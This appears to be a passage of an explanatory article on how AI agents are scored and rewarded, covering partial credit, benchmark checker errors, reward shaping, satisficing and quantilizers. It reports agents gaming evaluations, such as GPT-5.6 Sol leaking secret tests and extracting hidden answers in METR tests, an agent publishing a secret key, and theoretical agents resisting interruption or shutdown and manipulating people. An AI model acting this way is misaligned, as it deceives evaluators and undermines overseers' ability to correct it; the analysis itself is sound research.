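| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but a much lower success rate. On the tasks it failed, GPT-5.5 got about as far as Opus 4.8 did on the tasks that it failed. Most of the gap between the partial scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 comes from the extra tasks that Opus 4.8 finished.

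XLANG Lab concludes that more computation mostly raises partial credit rather than the number of completed tasks, but the figures don't support this very well. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, and it scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit and 7.6 points higher on success. These are also different models, so the extra computation may not explain either gain.

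A success rate can exaggerate small improvements on long tasks. If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability, it completes the task 6% of the time when that probability is 0.90, 25% when it is 0.95, and 76% when it is 0.99. Real checkpoints aren't independent. Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of them and completed about one in five tasks, whereas it would have completed fewer than one in ten million if they were independent. It must therefore do very well on some tasks and badly on others.

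In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a simpler example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which scores models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

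Which score is more useful depends on what the user can do with unfinished work. If all checkpoints count equally, an expense claim that meets 26 of 27 scores 0.96. That score is fair if the failed checkpoint is a file name, which the user can change, but not if it is the amount of money claimed.

### When the checker is wrong

Both scores rely on a program that checks whether the agent did what the task required. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 attempts the models disagreed on and 30 of those they agreed on.

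In an audit of recorded agent failures, 15.3% were wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the failures, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. For example, one agent failed even though it correctly listed the five books that a set of posts recommended. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken, as when an agent had to report a battery's charge on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The rate of wrong verdicts varied from zero among 24 failures on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, it does not estimate how often agents passed without doing the task.

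Partial scores are less sensitive than full-marks rates to checkpoints that reject correct work. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints has an independent 1% chance of doing so. A perfect solution loses 1% of its partial score on average, but it fails to get full marks 24% of the time. A broken task affects both measures equally. In *RSIAgent*, one of 82 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0* had no valid score after a setup failure and counted as zero in both averages, so no agent could score more than 98.8% on either.

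### Why rewards for full success are hard to learn from

An agent that learns by trial and error needs some attempts to score better than others. Suppose the delivery robot has 20 trips, only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences earns a reward, and the robot chooses at random. It will need about a million attempts on average to earn its first reward. Until then, every attempt scores zero, even one with 19 correct trips.

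Training language models involves the same difficulty. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, and the above-average attempts are then made more likely. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each of eight attempts, all eight fail about 92% of the time. They then have equal scores, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

*MAGMA-Bench* reports that, before its extra training, Qwen3-4B completed none of the jobs that required 46 or more actions, so a reward for complete jobs would have been zero on every attempt at them. It completed 3.4% of the subgoals on jobs of 46 to 65 actions and 2.0% on longer ones, so a reward for subgoals would at least have varied. Bernat and colleagues avoided the problem by training the model on more than 260,000 examples of correct decisions instead of on rewards.

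### Adding rewards for progress without changing the goal

The obvious remedy is to add rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. The risk is that the extra rewards change what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this risk. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

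F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Over three steps the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)) + γ(γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)) + γ²(γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)) = γ³Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

Over any number of steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the only term left is −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In tasks that never end, the last term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

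The same argument works from any state along the way. If Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action *a* in state *s* and following some policy from then on, the total with shaping is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, it doesn't change which action is best. The equation holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra rewards is also nearly optimal without them.

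For the delivery robot, suppose the original reward is 1 for delivering at least ten crates and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be the number of crates delivered so far divided by 10, except in the final state, where it is 0.

| Action sequence | Extra reward, trip 1 | Extra reward, trip 2 | Extra reward, trip 3 | Original reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLL | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 1 |
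| LLG | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| LLL | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With potential-based shaping, the robot gets some reward after its first trip, but all of that reward is subtracted at the last step, so LLL still earns nothing for its nine crates. The feedback comes earlier, but the goal stays binary. A satisfaction function gives lasting credit for the nine crates.

The best potential for a state is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from there. With that potential, the best action in each state has a value of zero and every other action has a negative value, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Designers don't know this total in advance, but they can estimate it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes a test on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended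 direction at least 80% of the time. Each square's potential is minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

In a harder version, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. The estimate is then

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is an estimate of how many steps it would take to reach the goal directly. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t once the agent has all four flags. This turns a count of subgoals into a potential.

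Shaping can also be seen as giving the agent a good first guess. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its Q estimates. A first guess can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of change except rescaling the original reward can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result and describes the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

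### Progress rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

Klassen uses a bicycle that should ride to a goal to show how partial credit can go wrong. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding one step forward and one step back gains 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it started. Without discounting, the bicycle can gain more points by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

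A potential that rises by 3 with each forward step also adds 3 for going forward, but it subtracts 3 for going back. The loop's total reward is then −2, the same as before shaping.

This happened in a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, if the delivery robot earned 0.1 for every crate it put down and lost nothing for picking one up, it could keep earning credit by picking up and putting down the same crate.

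Rewarding the agent only when its progress rate reaches a new high would prevent such loops, because repeating a step never sets a new high. It could still change the goal, because the rewards add up to the highest progress the agent ever reached. The robot that delivers eight crates and then takes four away would keep all of its reward.

### Partial rewards for finished answers

A language model that writes a program often gets a single score, after it has finished. Potential-based shaping helps only if someone can also score the unfinished program. Developers can instead reward the share of *unit tests* (small automatic checks of what a program does) that the program passes. For essays or advice, they can use a *rubric*, a checklist with credit for each item. Both methods produce fewer tied scores among attempts, but they also change the goal.

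Suppose a model can solve a programming task in two ways. The cautious way always passes nine tests out of ten. The ambitious way passes all ten with probability 0.7 and six otherwise. As with LLL and LLG when garden trips are unreliable, an all-or-nothing reward favours the ambitious way and the share of tests passed favours the cautious one, so a model that maximises the share will never write a fully correct program. A program that fails one test in ten probably has a bug, whereas a customer may be happy with nine crates.

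Partial credit can also reward work that only looks like progress. If four of the ten tests check that the program rejects bad input, a program that rejects all input scores 0.4. A model whose serious attempts score 0.3 would then learn to write programs that reject everything. With an all-or-nothing reward, both kinds of attempt would score zero. To avoid rewarding false progress, XLANG Lab checks that the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* represent meaningful progress and have balanced weights.

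Another weakness of rubrics is that whoever or whatever judges each item can make mistakes. XLANG Lab uses language models as judges only where a direct check is difficult, and their judgements make up 11.53% of the total score. The judges answer yes-or-no questions, and XLANG Lab tests them on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. In *MAGMA-Bench*, rejected answers account for 19.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of those answers were wrongly rejected.

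An agent may also have to judge its own progress. In Murphy's design, an agent that declares its goal finished receives

σ × r + (1 − σ) × r<sub>min</sub>

where r is the ordinary reward, r<sub>min</sub> is a penalty and σ is the agent's own satisfaction score. If r is 1, r<sub>min</sub> is −1 and σ is 0.9, the agent gets 0.8. This makes sense if σ is the probability that the goal is met, because 0.8 is then the expected reward. If σ is the share of the work done, the agent gets most of the reward for stopping early. Murphy notes that σ needs an independent source of correct values to learn from, since an agent that trained σ on its own output would learn nothing.

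### Scores and cheating

Agents can raise their scores in ways a test's designers didn't intend, whether or not the test gives partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the checker verifies only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. Its designers look for such gaps by hand, by running tests that coding agents write, and by reading records of what agents did.

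They also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from applications in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Not all of this is cheating, because a user may not care whether the agent clicks a button or runs a command. But in some runs, the agent did harm that wouldn't show up in a score for the finished work. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed but published a secret access key with it, which is a case of an omitted feature.

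A recent example comes from METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do. In June 2026, it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The time horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the AI system completes in half of its attempts, not how long the system can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

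METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended mostly on how to score it:

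| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these rules measures ability cleanly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

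Giving partial credit for each task wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody would still have to decide how much credit to give a cheating attempt. METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on how the instructions are worded, so the same model could get a different result with different prompts. It doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It bases its view that the model was not far beyond others at the time on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

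## Aiming below the maximum

The delivery robot does the most damage when it pursues the highest deadline score, so an obvious remedy is to set a lower target. An agent that can stop below the maximum also has less reason to cheat to reach it. How well this works depends on how the agent chooses among the options that meet the lower target, since these usually include both good and bad ones.

### Good enough

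In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described how people choose when they can't examine every option. They set an *aspiration level*, look at options one after another and take the first that reaches it. For example, someone selling her house might accept the first offer above a price she had in mind. Simon called this *satisficing*.

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) writes the aspiration level x<sub>0</sub> as a function, in a language that lets a computer verify proofs:

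u(x) = 1 if x > x<sub>0</sub>, and 0 otherwise

This turns a graded score back into a binary goal, and somebody has to choose the level needed to pass. The formula requires an option to score above that level, so LLL, which scores 0.75, fails when the level is exactly 0.75. On the more usual reading, reaching the level is enough.

On that reading, a level of 0.75 allows LLL, the sequence with the highest intended value, and also the other seven, since none of them scores lower. The robot's choice depends entirely on the order in which it checks the sequences. If it tries road trips first, it takes LLL, and if it tries garden trips first, it takes GGG, as a maximiser would. If it checks them in random order, the average intended value is 0.65. A level of 0.80 excludes LLL, so the highest intended value the customer can get is 0.70, from GLL or LGL. A designer who hasn't thought of the garden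 has no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.80.

One reply is to add a second rule for choosing between the acceptable options. Suppose the robot takes the acceptable sequence that uses the least battery power, and soft ground makes garden trips use more. With a level of 0.75, it then chooses LLL, although neither the level nor the battery rule refers to the garden. But this works only because the trips that damage the garden also use more power. If crossing the flower beds saved power, the robot would choose GGG under the same rule.

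Setting the level too high causes a different problem for an agent that learns from experience. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses a model in which the agent takes the action with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average result − aspiration level)

Suppose two actions have average results of 0.8 and 0.6. With a level of 0.7, the better action has a positive value that grows as the agent repeats it, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 0.9, both values are negative, and repeating either action lowers its value further. The agent therefore keeps switching and still chooses the worse action in about a quarter of its trials. It would do better with a lower level, and one remedy the paper examines is adjusting the level based on what the agent observes.

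*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) favours satisficing because people call someone to account for a failure, and a result can fall short of the best possible without being a failure. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of runaway optimisation. Satisficing becomes difficult when a task has several criteria, such as timeliness, safety and use of resources. Somebody then has to combine them into one standard, again choosing between a minimum, a product and a weighted sum, and revise that standard as conditions change.

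### Never quite certain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving a powerful agent a limited goal, such as ten crates instead of as many as possible, may make little difference. In his example, an AI system has to make a million paperclips. If it maximises the probability that it has made a million, it never has a reason to stop, because a sensible agent never gives exactly zero probability to having miscounted. It can count again or build better instruments for counting. It may also gain a little certainty by making sure that nobody interrupts it.

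Suppose the delivery robot has no limit on trips and thinks there is a 1% chance that the order is incomplete. Each further check halves that chance. After *n* checks, the probability of full attainment is

1 − 0.01 / 2<sup>n</sup>

which rises with every check and never reaches 1. Like the owner of the cheese that scores higher every day, the robot has no best moment to stop. The cap in the satisfaction function makes no difference, because sending an eleventh crate still makes it more likely that ten have arrived.

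The robot eventually stops checking if each check carries a penalty. Suppose a complete order is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.0001. The sixth check adds about 0.00016 to the probability of success and the seventh adds about 0.00008, so the robot stops after six. Even if the penalty were a hundred times smaller, it would stop after 13. The argument therefore applies to agents that assign no penalty to gaining extra certainty, or that use the penalty only to break ties, as the dual criterion does, but not to every agent with a limited goal.

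A penalty limits only the effects it measures. If each check takes the robot back through the garden and the penalty covers only battery power, the robot makes six more trips with no penalty for their effects on the garden. A more capable agent could also find actions with very large effects that, by its own calculations, incur only a small penalty.

Another repair is to cap the required probability. If 99.9% is enough, the robot can stop after four checks, but it can also keep checking, since more certainty still meets the requirement. Bostrom replies that the agent still needs a way to find an acceptable plan, and "maximise the probability" is a simple method that finds one whenever one exists. The robot may also be unable to reach the cap. If its sensors can never make it more than 99.5% sure, no plan qualifies, and its behaviour depends on what the designers told it to do in that case.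 If they told it to get as close as possible, it will go back to maximising the probability.

A satisficer could even build a maximiser. Suppose the robot can write a program that controls a second robot and maximises the deadline score. This plan scores 1, so it passes any threshold and the satisficer may choose it. Safety again depends on the order of search, since the robot would normally find simpler plans such as LLL first. A rule against creating maximisers would be more direct, but the designers would have to define what counts as one, and the definition would have to cover programs that other people write at the agent's request.

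### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the need for such a limit with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D over actions that the designers trust, for example one based on what people do. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of what D would produce, so q = 0.1 means the best-scoring tenth.

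More exactly, if D gives action *a* the probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it D(a)/q if it lies within the top fraction and 0 if it lies below. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. No action's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action *a* does, which may be anything as long as it is never negative. Then

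expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of (D(a) / q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D

The designers need only a distribution whose expected harm is small enough that they could tolerate 1/q times as much. They don't need to know what the harm is.

For the delivery robot, let all eight sequences be equally likely under D. The bound on garden trips is then 1.5/q.

| q | Top fraction by deadline score | Average score | Average garden trips | Bound on garden trips | Average intended value |
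|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 0.875 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 3/4 | GGG, GGL, GLG, LGG, GLL, LGL | 0.908 | 1.83 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | GGG, GGL, GLG, LGG | 0.938 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 1/4 | GGG, GGL | 0.975 | 2.50 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 1/8 | GGG | 1.000 | 3.00 | 12 | 0.55 |

With q = 1/2, the robot makes 2.25 garden trips on average, compared with 1.5 under D and 3 for the maximiser. Its average intended value is 0.60, above the maximiser's 0.55 but below the 0.65 for a robot that ignores the scores and drives at random. The bound doesn't help, because no sequence has more than three garden trips.

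The bound is much more useful against rare disasters. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the plans people would use cuts a power cable, and that this plan scores highest. A maximiser cuts the cable on every delivery, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cuts it at most once in 1,000 deliveries. The same reasoning limits the chance that the agent builds a maximiser, if the people whose plans D describes hardly ever build one.

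A quantilizer fixes q, whereas a satisficer that picks at random from its acceptable options fixes a minimum score, so its q depends on what fraction of plans reach that score. The two can give the same result, as they do with eight equally likely sequences, a threshold of 0.90 and q = 1/2. But if only one plan in a million reaches the threshold, the satisficer will choose from that millionth, and the harm can be a million times what it is under D.

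Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee. If all the harm comes from the action whose probability a method raises most relative to D, expected harm rises by the same factor as that probability. To limit the worst case to a factor of 1/q, a method must therefore raise no action's probability by more than that factor, and the quantilizer gets the highest average score among methods that obey this limit. A reader commenting on *explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work. Designers can use it when they can describe a safe way of acting but know only that the harm can't be negative.

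The guarantee can also be strongest without a quantilizer. The garden damage under D lowers the value to the customer by 0.225 on average, so the intended value can't fall below the average score minus 0.225/q. This lower bound is 0.65 for q = 1, 0.61 for q = 3/4 and 0.49 for q = 1/2. A designer who knew the average damage, but not which sequences caused it, would therefore do best to leave D unchanged.

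### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers scores that can leave out good things as well as bad ones. Suppose the four highest-scoring sequences each have a hidden loss of 10, and the other four each have a hidden gain of 10. The hidden effects average zero under D, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 chooses only from the four with losses. Carey proves that if the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying D gives any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying D or maximising the score.

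He then compared quantilizers, maximisers and imitators on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score and recordings of people doing the task. A car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far to the right it was, and the maximiser parked it on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and the maximiser made it lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

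The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too broad. The results also don't match the theory very well, because the guarantee applies only to pinball, one of the tasks where the quantilizers did worse than imitation. Carey points out that his programs only approximated quantilizers, since they learned from a limited number of recordings and copied them imperfectly.

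The result also depends on D. Treating all eight sequences as equally likely is not a trustworthy way to deliver crates, because it makes terrible sequences as likely as good ones. Suppose D comes instead from the human driver who always makes one garden trip, so that GLL, LGL and LLG are equally likely. With q = 2/3, the quantilizer drops LLG, which raises the average intended value from about 0.68 for the driver to 0.70, with no extra damage. But it can never choose LLL, the best option, because the driver never did.

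Hard tasks make this worse. If people would find a working plan only once in a million attempts, q has to be about a millionth for the system to find one reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the usual harm.

It also matters whether the quantilizer ranks single trips or whole sequences. Suppose the robot quantilizes each trip separately, with L and G equally likely and q = 1/2. G is always the better-scoring half, so the robot ends up with GGG every time, eight times as often as under D. The factor of 2 applies to each trip, so over three trips it becomes 8. Over thousands of decisions, the factor grows so large that it puts practically no limit on the agent. Ranking whole sequences avoids this problem, but as decisions are added, there are soon far too many sequences to list.

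*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) counts quantilizers among the methods that tend to keep options open whatever their objective. To see why, suppose one opening move leaves three outcomes possible and another leaves only one, with all four outcomes equally likely under D. Averaged over every way of assigning the scores to the outcomes, a quantilizer chooses the move that leaves three outcomes three quarters of the time, which is as often as D does. If D reflects what careful people do, it may favour the other move, and the bound would then keep the quantilizer from choosing the three-outcome move more than 1/q times as often as D does.

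### Quantilizers and current training methods

Developers already use something close to a quantilizer when they have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that scores best. An answer can be kept only if it is among the *n*, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its usual probability. Keeping the best of ten therefore makes any answer at most ten times as likely as usual, which is the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

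When developers train a model on people's ratings, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This is less strict than quantilization. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new model than under the original. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 has a divergence of at most 0.69 and can at most double the probability of a one-in-a-billion action. Another model could take that action 4% of the time and have a divergence of about 0.66.

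So a low penalty doesn't give Taylor's guarantee, and it isn't obvious how to train a model that has it. A reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls this an open problem. The reply compares quantilizers with risk-averse AI systems. A risk-averse system still maximises expected utility, so it relies on the right utility function, while a quantilizer relies on the right distribution.

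### Aiming at a range

The SatisfIA project tries to design agents without giving them any quantity to increase. Each agent instead receives an *aspiration*, a target range for the expected result. An aspiration can have an upper limit, which makes overshooting as much of a failure as falling short, whereas a satisficer's range has no upper limit, so the highest score always qualifies.

For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that could follow. If its target lies between them, it can take the action and keep the target. Otherwise, it picks one action that would give too little and one that would give too much, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After each step, it works out a new target for what remains.

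Suppose the delivery robot should get an expected deadline score of exactly 0.82.

| Before trip | Target for remaining score | Reachable after L | Reachable after G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 1.00 | L |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.60 | L with probability 0.6, G with probability 0.4 |
| 3, after LL | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | G |
| 3, after LG | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | L |

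After the first road trip, which earns 0.30, the robot still needs 0.52. A second road trip can bring at most 0.50 and a garden trip at least 0.55, so the robot has to randomize between them. It ends with LLG 60% of the time and LGL 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.82. Both sequences include one garden trip, and the expected intended value is 0.67.

But an agent can meet an average target by mixing extreme outcomes. The robot could also reach 0.82 by choosing GGG with probability 0.28 and LLL otherwise. Similarly, a program that must return the world's average temperature to a target could gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Keeping each step's target close to the previous one makes such gambles less likely, and a designer can also tell the agent to prefer plans whose results vary little.

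*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges and for at most one euro each, becomes a region of acceptable combinations. At each step the agent shifts this region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each candidate action can achieve. It then chooses randomly among the candidates, with probabilities that keep the expected result inside the original region. Dima and colleagues prove that this works whenever the target is achievable, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

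A region can also be defined by probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of a complete order and at most a 1% chance of damaging a water pipe. The second limit stops the agent from putting the pipe at greater risk to make a complete order more likely, but such limits cover only the harms that somebody anticipated.

Usually only a few policies reach the maximum, but many fall within a range. The project uses this wider choice to guard against harms that nobody listed, by having the agent choose among those policies using general safety criteria. One criterion is how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people usually do. Dima and colleagues recommend treating these criteria as preferences and keeping some randomness, because an agent that strictly minimised an incomplete safety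 measure would repeat the mistake of maximising an incomplete objective.

These criteria may also fail to detect the harm. The delivery robot can produce the same number of different futures after a road trip as after a garden trip, so the unpredictability criterion rates the two routes equally. Choosing at random doesn't help much when harmful options are common. Seven of the eight sequences damage the garden, and every expected score above 0.75 requires some chance of a garden trip.

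The published tests mostly concern computation. In small random worlds, Dima and colleagues found that the preparatory work grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, but couldn't prove it always would. They also report preliminary signs that an agent could learn the necessary figures by trial and error when there is only one quantity. Neither result shows that these agents do less harm than maximisers.

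Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote the paper, has since worked with Ram Potham on an objective that the agent maximizes only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses human power as the objective, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) calculates it from each person's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, combined across people and over time. The delivery robot would then have a reason to spare the garden if damaging it reduced what the garden's owner could do there, even if she never mentioned the garden.

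The 2025 paper tests the idea in a small grid world and concludes that it might be safer than ordinary reward maximisation. It also lists behaviour that the objective could encourage, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to let them pause or destroy the system. It calls for tests with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.
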